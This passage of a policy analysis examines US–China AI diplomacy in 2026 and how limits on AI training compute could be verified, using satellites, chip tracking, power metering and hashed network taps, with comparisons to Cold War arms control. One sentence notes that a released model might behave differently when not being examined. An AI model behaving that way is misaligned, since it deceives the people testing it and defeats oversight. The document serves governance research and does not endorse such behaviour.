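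Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As it ended, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table compares these and later statements.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits; next exchange in November |
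| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agenda for the dialogue | Testing advanced models before release; keeping human judgement in command | No specific work areas |
| Military use, November | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous major actions | AI in general to stay under human control; no mention of military use |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters a little, because a treaty that covered only superintelligence in the usual sense would leave out almost all the AI that armies and companies use today.

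The difference over the agenda matters more. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not mention this. The United States and the Soviet Union also failed to agree on the definition of a "heavy" missile in SALT I in 1972, but they did sign the same text on everything else.

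It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may have counted it as the promised exchange. Neither China's readout nor Bessent's account of the meeting mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any result from one.

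### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November, the day after the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
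- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- no major military operation should start "without a human being involved"

The first version is much broader than the other two. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would violate it. The other two would probably allow the attack, because one truck is hardly a major operation and a human would have launched the mission. All three leave open what "involved" means. The word covers an officer who studies the evidence for an hour, and arguably also one who presses a button to approve a list of 500 targets.

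The official Chinese account does not mention this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He is saying what should happen, and he does not mention armed forces. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The agreement may well have been real, since Bessent was on the trip and China has long voiced similar concerns. But a promise that one side announces in a television interview and the other does not repeat is a poor basis for later complaints about a violation. In late November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

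This table classifies the four understandings.

| Understanding | Type | Basis | Verification or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Political commitment | Leaders' statement | None |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Confidence-building measure | Separate but similar announcements | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Confidence-building measure | Separate but similar announcements | None |
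| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Political commitment, at most | An American official's account | None |

The two promises about human control rule out certain uses of AI, so they could become binding limits if the governments wrote them into a treaty. Making the dialogue and the channel more formal would not create limits, because neither restricts anything.

### Chips and guardrails

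On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Such export controls limit what China can build but do not limit the United States, which imposes them alone to preserve its lead in chips.

The restrictions did not spoil the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Soviet leaders had shown similar patience in 1972, when they received Nixon two weeks after he mined Haiphong. But the American and Soviet delegations had been negotiating for two and a half years and were close to a treaty. Trump and Xi had no AI agreement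 ready to sign in Shenzhen, so they gained less by protecting the meeting from a quarrel.

Trump, who wanted to keep the American lead, had not asked for such an agreement. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), he said in September that he intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and called the Department of Justice the main guardrail. A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI.

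China takes the opposite position, at least in public. A foreign ministry spokesman called for a global system of AI governance centred on the UN and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China risks little by supporting UN rules while Washington is certain to block them, so its support is weak evidence of what it would sign.

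Bessent said that the agreement that humans should control major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He was probably right, and that may be why the agreement was easy to reach. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a pair of teleprinter links that carried written messages between Washington and Moscow. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the two governments wanted something faster. They signed a memorandum to set up the hotline on 20 June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

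Negotiators had been working on a test ban for years before anyone signed the hotline memorandum, and the foreign ministers signed the treaty more than three weeks before the link started working on 30 August. The hotline did not produce the treaty, although alarm over the Cuban missile crisis contributed to both. The AI channel has no comparable negotiation alongside it.

The AI channel was also much vaguer. An annex to the 1963 memorandum specified the route of the cable, the equipment at each end and how the two governments would share the cost. Each government had to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and the link was working ten weeks after the signing. Nearly eight weeks after the September summit, no public document explained who would staff the AI channel, which incidents required a warning or what the other side should do on receiving one. The two governments may have settled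 some of this privately.

The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency either, but it did not need to, because its purpose was to let two leaders write to each other whenever they wished. The AI channel is supposed to carry warnings about particular events, which makes it more like the US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on nuclear accidents. That agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Officials could tell fairly easily whether an event met that description, but it is harder to tell when a misbehaving AI model has become a matter for another government. The company that runs the model may also know about the problem first.

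EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for sending a warning, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. An example with invented numbers shows why a channel without clear criteria could even make this worse. Suppose American officials discover that software from China has broken into a power company, and they put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. They believe that China would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, and that it would send a false one as cover in 30 percent of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

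(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125,

or about 13 percent. If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75.

Before the channel existed, China's silence would not have changed the officials' estimate of 30 percent. Now silence makes China look guilty, so if China stayed silent only because it considered the accident too minor to report, the channel would have made a crisis more likely. The first calculation also depends on an attacker being less likely to send a warning than a government that has had an accident. If China would send one equally often in both cases, a warning would not help the Americans distinguish an attack from an accident.

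A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The September 2026 summit addressed part of this problem. The two governments also agreed there to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

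### Nuclear arms control in the same year

The lack of an AI treaty might be due to something peculiar to AI, such as the difficulty of monitoring software, or to the politics of 2026. Comparing AI with nuclear missiles helps separate these explanations, because governments have known for decades how to monitor missiles by satellite and inspection. If the great powers could not agree to limit missiles in 2026 either, the novelty of AI cannot fully explain why there is no AI treaty.

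New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no treaty limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. According to Perry World House, the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that China's nuclear build-up had made the US arsenal too small.

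Trump wanted a "new, improved and modernized" treaty that included China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia are thought to have more than 5,000 each. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The argument may be self-serving, but it is hard to design a treaty that avoids it. A freeze would keep China outnumbered by each of the others by about eight to one. If all three countries halved their arsenals, the ratio would stay the same, and China would be left with about 300 warheads. An equal ceiling of 1,500 would let China more than double its arsenal but require the other two to scrap about 70 percent of theirs, which neither is likely to accept.

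Having three parties makes parity harder to define, too. Let U, R and C be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. Suppose Washington insists on matching its two rivals together, in case it has to fight both, and Moscow insists on matching Washington. Then

U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U,

which together require C ≤ 0. Both demands can be met only if China disarms completely. One of the two governments would have to settle for less than it considers safe, and this difficulty did not arise in 1972, when the Chinese arsenal was tiny.

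American missile defence gives China another reason to refuse. In January 2025 Trump announced a plan for a national system, later known as the Golden Dome. Such a defence threatens a small arsenal far more than a large one. China would therefore be expected, on McNamara's 1966 argument, to build more missiles in response, though its build-up had begun years before the announcement.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation, but the leaders' "Declaration toward Peace" contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced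 to comply with the declaration (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

The sentence about nuclear war has not always been followed by a treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev first issued it jointly in Geneva in November 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The leaders of the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

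### How far the comparison with missiles goes

On the same day in the same city, the leaders made a political commitment on nuclear weapons and, by Bessent's account, another on AI. Neither commitment limited either country's arsenal. Methods for counting missiles are old and well tested, so the lack of a nuclear limit suggests that political obstacles were enough to prevent a binding limit in 2026, and that better ways to monitor AI might not have produced one.

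But several of those political obstacles were specific to nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine divided the United States and Russia, while a treaty on advanced AI could begin with the United States and China alone. China's objection that its arsenal is much smaller also does not carry over directly, because the two countries are closer in AI than in warheads. An AI agreement could therefore be politically easier than a nuclear one, even in the same year and with the same presidents.

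The missile case does not fully remove the problem of verification, either. New START counted deployed missiles and the warheads on them, but no US–Russian treaty has included inspections to count the warheads in storage. A country with a small arsenal also relies on hiding some of its missiles, because an enemy that knew where they all were might destroy them in a first strike. Inspections would therefore endanger China more than the United States or Russia. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which could give China a security reason to refuse inspections even though the methods work.

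An AI treaty might face technical obstacles as well as political ones. Perry World House lists the speed of technical change, governments' wish to stay flexible while a technology is young and the role of private companies, but thinks people often overstate these difficulties. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as the models do. Commercial AI also has partly public testing standards, which a treaty could cite more easily than the details of a secret weapons programme. The centre sees more promise in agreements that cover AI and nuclear weapons together than in agreements on either alone. It is launching a project to look for such agreements, so some optimism is to be expected. Its argument about slow adoption is a good one for military AI, but much weaker for limits on the models that companies train, which can improve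 greatly within a year.

A treaty against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be a better test of what prevents binding limits on AI. The United States and China both said in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither would give up a lead that it admits to wanting. Verification would be very hard, but governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of verifying it. Two years after Biden and Xi made their statement, the two countries still had not turned it into a treaty. They might have wanted to keep their options open, Washington's dislike of international rules on AI might have stopped them, or nobody in either capital might have made a treaty a priority. Fear of losing the AI race does not explain the lack of a treaty well.

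## Whether limits on AI could be monitored

The United States could count Soviet missile silos in satellite images and detect the debris of atmospheric nuclear tests from far away. A trained AI model is harder to monitor because it is a file that its owner can copy, and the outside of a building doesn't show what software is running inside. The closest equivalent to a silo is the hardware needed to train the model.

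Developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Most proposals therefore call for monitoring *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for this choice: training on that scale needs physical infrastructure, governments can restrict access to the chips, and computation comes in countable units.

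Regulators have already used the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above a threshold also set in operations. Both relied on figures supplied by the developers themselves, which rival governments would probably not accept from each other.

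### A rule for large training runs

Daley describes a rule that the United States and China might adopt. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and submit it to monitoring. Undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. Both countries could go on building more powerful models, but each would have warning of the other's progress. The rule would still be a binding limit, though a narrow one, because it would forbid large secret training runs.

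Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking such a rule into four tasks. Monitors have to confirm that:

- the declared work really ran as described
- the declared work obeys the rules
- the known data centres did no undeclared work
- no hidden data centres exist

A cheat will go for whichever task the monitors do worst, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part.

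How much computing power a cheat would have to hide depends on the threshold. Researchers often measure clusters in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose that one H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40 percent of its top speed. A cluster of N chips then reaches a threshold of C operations after

t = C / (4 × 10¹⁴ × N) seconds.

| Size of cluster | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
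|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

Proposals differ a thousandfold on how much computation should make a training run illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that set a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), whose draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development.

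### What is visible from outside

A large data centre stands out in satellite images mainly because of its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small need cooling towers. These signs disappear as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed every one below.

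| Size of facility | Approximate power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Almost none; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites could help enforce Daley's rule if its threshold were high, but not if it were low. By the figures above, a hidden facility of 1,000 chips would need eight years to break the rule at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the model would be far out of date by then. At 10²⁴ it would need only a month. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of the smallest detectable facility rests on a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones, but a government that deliberately concealed a facility might hide one of 10,000 chips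 or more, though 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records could help monitors find data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Monitors would need the electricity company's cooperation, and a facility with its own generator would not appear in the company's records.

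The supply chain is easier to watch than the finished chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make the fast memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the final packaging. With their cooperation, monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a known data centre. For chips already in use, the records are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips have no identifiable owner. Most are probably scattered among small buyers, but together they would be enough to equip several large secret facilities.

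Monitors could also check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A reply within four thousandths of a second proves that the chip is less than 600 kilometres away, because light could not travel further and return in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Unlike satellite photography, this method works only if the owner lets its chips reply.

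An AI treaty could protect each government's ability to monitor the other with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the inspection provisions of 33 arms control treaties. They found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The United States and China could copy these clauses, which would make disguising a data centre a violation in itself.

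### From analogy to engineering

Even after finding a data centre, monitors enforcing Daley's rule would have to learn quickly what its chips were doing. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a cluster can train a medical model and a cyberweapon on the same day. A known cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so an annual inspection would probably come too late. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend continuous remote monitoring, with on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also expect difficulty recruiting inspectors, because international agencies pay $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

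Research on this problem began with analogies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found that the strongest systems had no known major failures, though weaker ones did fail. For years, international nuclear inspectors focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, including in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb. Baker concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepared for it. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a modest early system that they could expand when the political will arose.

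Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, drew on five security agreements and likewise judged verification essential. They noted that the United States had rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' trade secrets. Both studies showed what a system for verifying limits on AI would have to achieve, but left most of the engineering to others.

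Researchers have since produced designs, measurements and lists of unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | A state might defeat them; some older chips would need replacing |
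| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | Hard to prove from the data that only declared work ran |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and monitors repeat samples of the declared work | Margins of error; needs a computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
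| Interviews | Monitors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying and intercepted communications | Hard to show the evidence to others |

Several layers help because a cheat must get past all of them. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, together they would catch it seven times in eight. But layers that rely on the same list of chips would not be independent, because they would all miss a cluster that was never on it. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that depend on people could start fairly soon. They expect that determined states could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve many of the problems they list.

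Experiments have lowered expectations for one of those layers, power metering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter alone could rule out little hidden computation, because the energy an operation uses varies with the type of calculation. Their estimate became far tighter when monitors could also repeat the declared work and measure the energy it needed, so a meter is more useful alongside access to the work than in place of it.

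*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for network taps in which all of a data centre's outside traffic would pass through a gateway. The gateway computes a *hash* of each piece of data, a short code that would be different if the data were changed, and sends only the hashes to the monitors. If the monitors later challenge a record, the operator has to produce the original inside a secure facility, where a computer checks that it matches the hash and the declared work.

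Monitors need to challenge only a small sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 percent chance of catching the operator, however many records there are. If one in a million is false, the chance is only 0.3 percent. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing a rule against large training runs, which involve a great deal of data, than a rule against a single forbidden act.

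Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their gateway is meant to stop the results of a forbidden computation from leaving unnoticed. It would not stop the computation itself or find hidden data centres or secret connections.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Governments could already monitor limits using trade data, cloud companies' billing records and visits to data centres. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's activity with 95 percent accuracy, though researchers have tested this only on operators who were not trying to disguise what they were doing. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had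 started in December 2026, they would have become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would give monitors more factories to watch.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) finds a similar gap among methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates three ways of checking where a chip is as highly effective, but neither of its two ways of checking what the chip is used for. Even location checks can fail. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that people connected to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy machines in place of servers already smuggled to China.

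Some of the political groundwork has begun. In July 2026 staff at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) links this request to verification technology. In November Chinese and Western researchers jointly published a survey of possible verification methods, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes methods of varying maturity and calls for research that both countries can trust. American and Soviet scientists also worked together on monitoring nuclear tests at Geneva in 1958, then argued for years over what their instruments could detect.

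### Better monitoring as better spying

More accurate monitoring may not bring an agreement closer. Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's observation that access that exposes cheating also exposes secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work.

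AI makes this worse, because software that finds violations in the data can also find other information there. A government has to consider what a rival might learn from the same records with the better AI available five years later. It will want to disclose less, which leaves the rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country can then cite this doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Each verification problem thus aggravates the others, and Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can leave less room for agreement.

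His remedy is *filterability*, meaning that the inspected side should be able to check exactly what information leaves its facilities, so it does not have to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be achieved against a hostile state.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed meets part of this demand. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the monitors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. The device works without any chip that both sides must trust, which matters because neither government would rely on a chip that the other might have altered. A smaller, more manageable problem remains, because the operator must still reveal its original data inside the secure facility when monitors challenge a record, and both governments must believe that the facility does not leak.

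Cryptographers go further with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) applies the method to commercial AI services and lists what customers would still learn, including the timing of responses, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the dates of model updates and a public log of outages. Daley had warned that outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is, and that a series of compliance reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Customers of a commercial service can already see most of this, so its operator gives up little. The same disclosures from a secret military cluster, which has no customers, would be valuable intelligence. The method covers a model answering questions, but zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation to be practical for the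 training of a large model.

Both designs suggest that engineers can reduce leakage a good deal and state fairly precisely what remains. Neither can remove the disclosure that Daley's rule requires, since a country that declares a large training run tells its rival that a more powerful model may be coming. The rule is meant to give this warning, so a government that wanted to surprise its rival would refuse it however good the cryptography was.

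Daley's argument is weaker for monitoring that the other side cannot prevent. Better satellites also made the United States and the Soviet Union better at spying on each other, but they still signed SALT I. Moscow could not keep the satellites away, so it lost little by accepting them. The vicious circle arises only when a government can refuse access, so it should matter little for a rule that relies on satellite images and a great deal for one that depends on records from inside data centres.

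Even there, governments have accepted comparable exposure. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they did so late in the Cold War, after years of agreements that required much less.

### Why a compute threshold wears out

A fixed limit on training computation would loosen much faster than a limit on warheads per missile, because 10²⁶ operations produce a better model every year. If improved methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer would need only 1/81 as much after four years. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a hidden facility of 1,000 H100s could train it in 36 days instead of eight years. To keep covering the same ability, the treaty would have to lower its threshold to a level at which satellites are little help in detecting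 violations.

Monitoring also becomes harder as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the computation a chip performs per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in five years. If satellites can reliably find only facilities above 10 megawatts, the amount of computation a facility can perform while staying below that threshold will grow at the same rate.

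A training run can also be split across several locations. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents and connected over the ordinary internet. These models are small compared with the leading ones. If the method works for much larger models, monitors will have to add up computation from several companies or countries to tell whether a run has crossed the threshold.

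Developers can also make a model more capable after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and giving them more computation for this can produce new abilities without a new training run for monitors to detect. Other techniques can improve an existing model cheaply. Daley therefore treats the threshold as a warning sign that governments should revise as the technology changes. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute can last, but they think verification can give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread.

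Lowering the threshold repeatedly would make the treaty more intrusive. The draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s, and a university department might own a cluster of 16. At that level, monitoring compute would lose its main advantage, which is that only a few very large organisations need watching.

### Which rules could be checked

Some rules on AI would be far easier to check than others. The earlier agreements offer a rough scale for comparison. Rivals could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from outside the country, underground tests gave more ambiguous signs, and germ weapons might give no distinctive sign at all.

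| Rule | What a rival could observe without access | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres above a very large size | Construction, cooling equipment and often power lines | Atmospheric test |
| No public release of certain models | The service itself | Atmospheric test |
| No undeclared large training runs | The data centre, but not the work inside | Underground test |
| No large-scale secret use of certain models | The data centre, but not the work inside | Underground test |
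| Humans must approve major military actions | The action, but rarely how anyone decided on it | Biological weapons |
| No research into certain methods | Very little | Biological weapons |
| No use of AI for certain harmful purposes | Sometimes the harm, but seldom its source | Biological weapons |

A public release is easy to detect because anyone can try the model. It would be harder to confirm that the developer had tested the model properly first, or that the model behaves the same way when it is not being examined. Some uses are also not advertised, such as running thousands of copies for cyberattacks. If these copies occupy a large data centre, monitors can see the building but need records from inside to find out what it is being used for, as with a secret training run.

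Daley's rule therefore belongs with the underground tests. In 1963, uncertainty about small explosions helped prevent a comprehensive ban, but seismologists kept improving their methods. The 1996 treaty banning all tests has a worldwide monitoring system with 337 facilities, based on ideas an international group of scientists had tested for two decades. Compute monitoring could improve in a similar way, though it has much less time, because chips and models change every year or two.

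A rule on military use would be much harder to verify. The same drone running the same software can attack with or without an officer's approval, and the only difference may be a small change to the settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. No comparable measurement yet shows what an AI system will do before it acts. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 and the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons are both promises about military use that would be hard to verify for this reason.

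Limits on AI research are the closest match to limits on biological weapons, because breaking them takes so little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Scher lists 28 possible measures, from code reviews to sting operations, and many depend on people disclosing what they know. Whistleblowers may be more useful here than for biological weapons, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the leading models. That advantage will shrink as AI systems take over the research.

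Monitoring rules against harmful uses also requires a reliable test for the forbidden behaviour. For a declared model, monitors might run such tests inside a secure facility without seeing the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic. But a single forbidden use takes hardly any computation and would be hard to find among millions of permitted ones.

Political conditions affect how much access governments will grant. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The INF Treaty got 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19, a difference Wan and colleagues attribute more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. They expect governments to accept reports and automatic triggers for AI sooner than deep access to models and training data.

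That would be enough to monitor a limit on the size of new data centres, at least while the most powerful models need very large ones. The difficulty of monitoring therefore cannot explain why the United States and China have no such limit, although it is a good explanation for why there is no verified ban on dangerous research. But a limit on data centres, the easiest rule to check, would hold back medical research and ordinary commerce along with dangerous models, whereas the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests placed almost no burden on civilians.

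## Relative strength and the expected prize for winning

The United States refused a workable ban on MIRVs while it was far ahead in them. Whether AI is a similar case depends on how far ahead the United States is in AI and what each government thinks the winner of the race will get.

### Models, chips, data centres and electricity

American companies make the best models, but Chinese companies follow closely. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Caixin Global (2026) reports a Stanford University finding that only 2.7 percent separates the two countries' top models. This gap looks smaller, but it can be consistent with the other estimates because a few points on a test may represent months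 of work.

The gap in chips is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 4 percent of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates 4 percent. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of all American production.

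Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also use American chips, some smuggled and some rented abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at seven to one. The gap between the two countries' biggest sites is wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true number could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

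China's advantage is electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one*, think its vast programme of building power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. But inefficient chips waste some of that advantage. The four AI buildings at China's Horinger site have 286 megawatts of capacity, enough to run about 220,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022. Three of the buildings were working in November. If the fourth holds as many chips as each of the others, the whole site will have about half the computing power of 220,000 H100s.

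| | Position in late 2026 | Nearest Cold War comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models | US ahead by six to nine months | A much shorter version of the MIRV lead |
| Chips | US ahead by about four years | The MIRV lead, about five years between first tests |
| Computing power in use | US ahead by seven to nine times | American warheads in 1963 |
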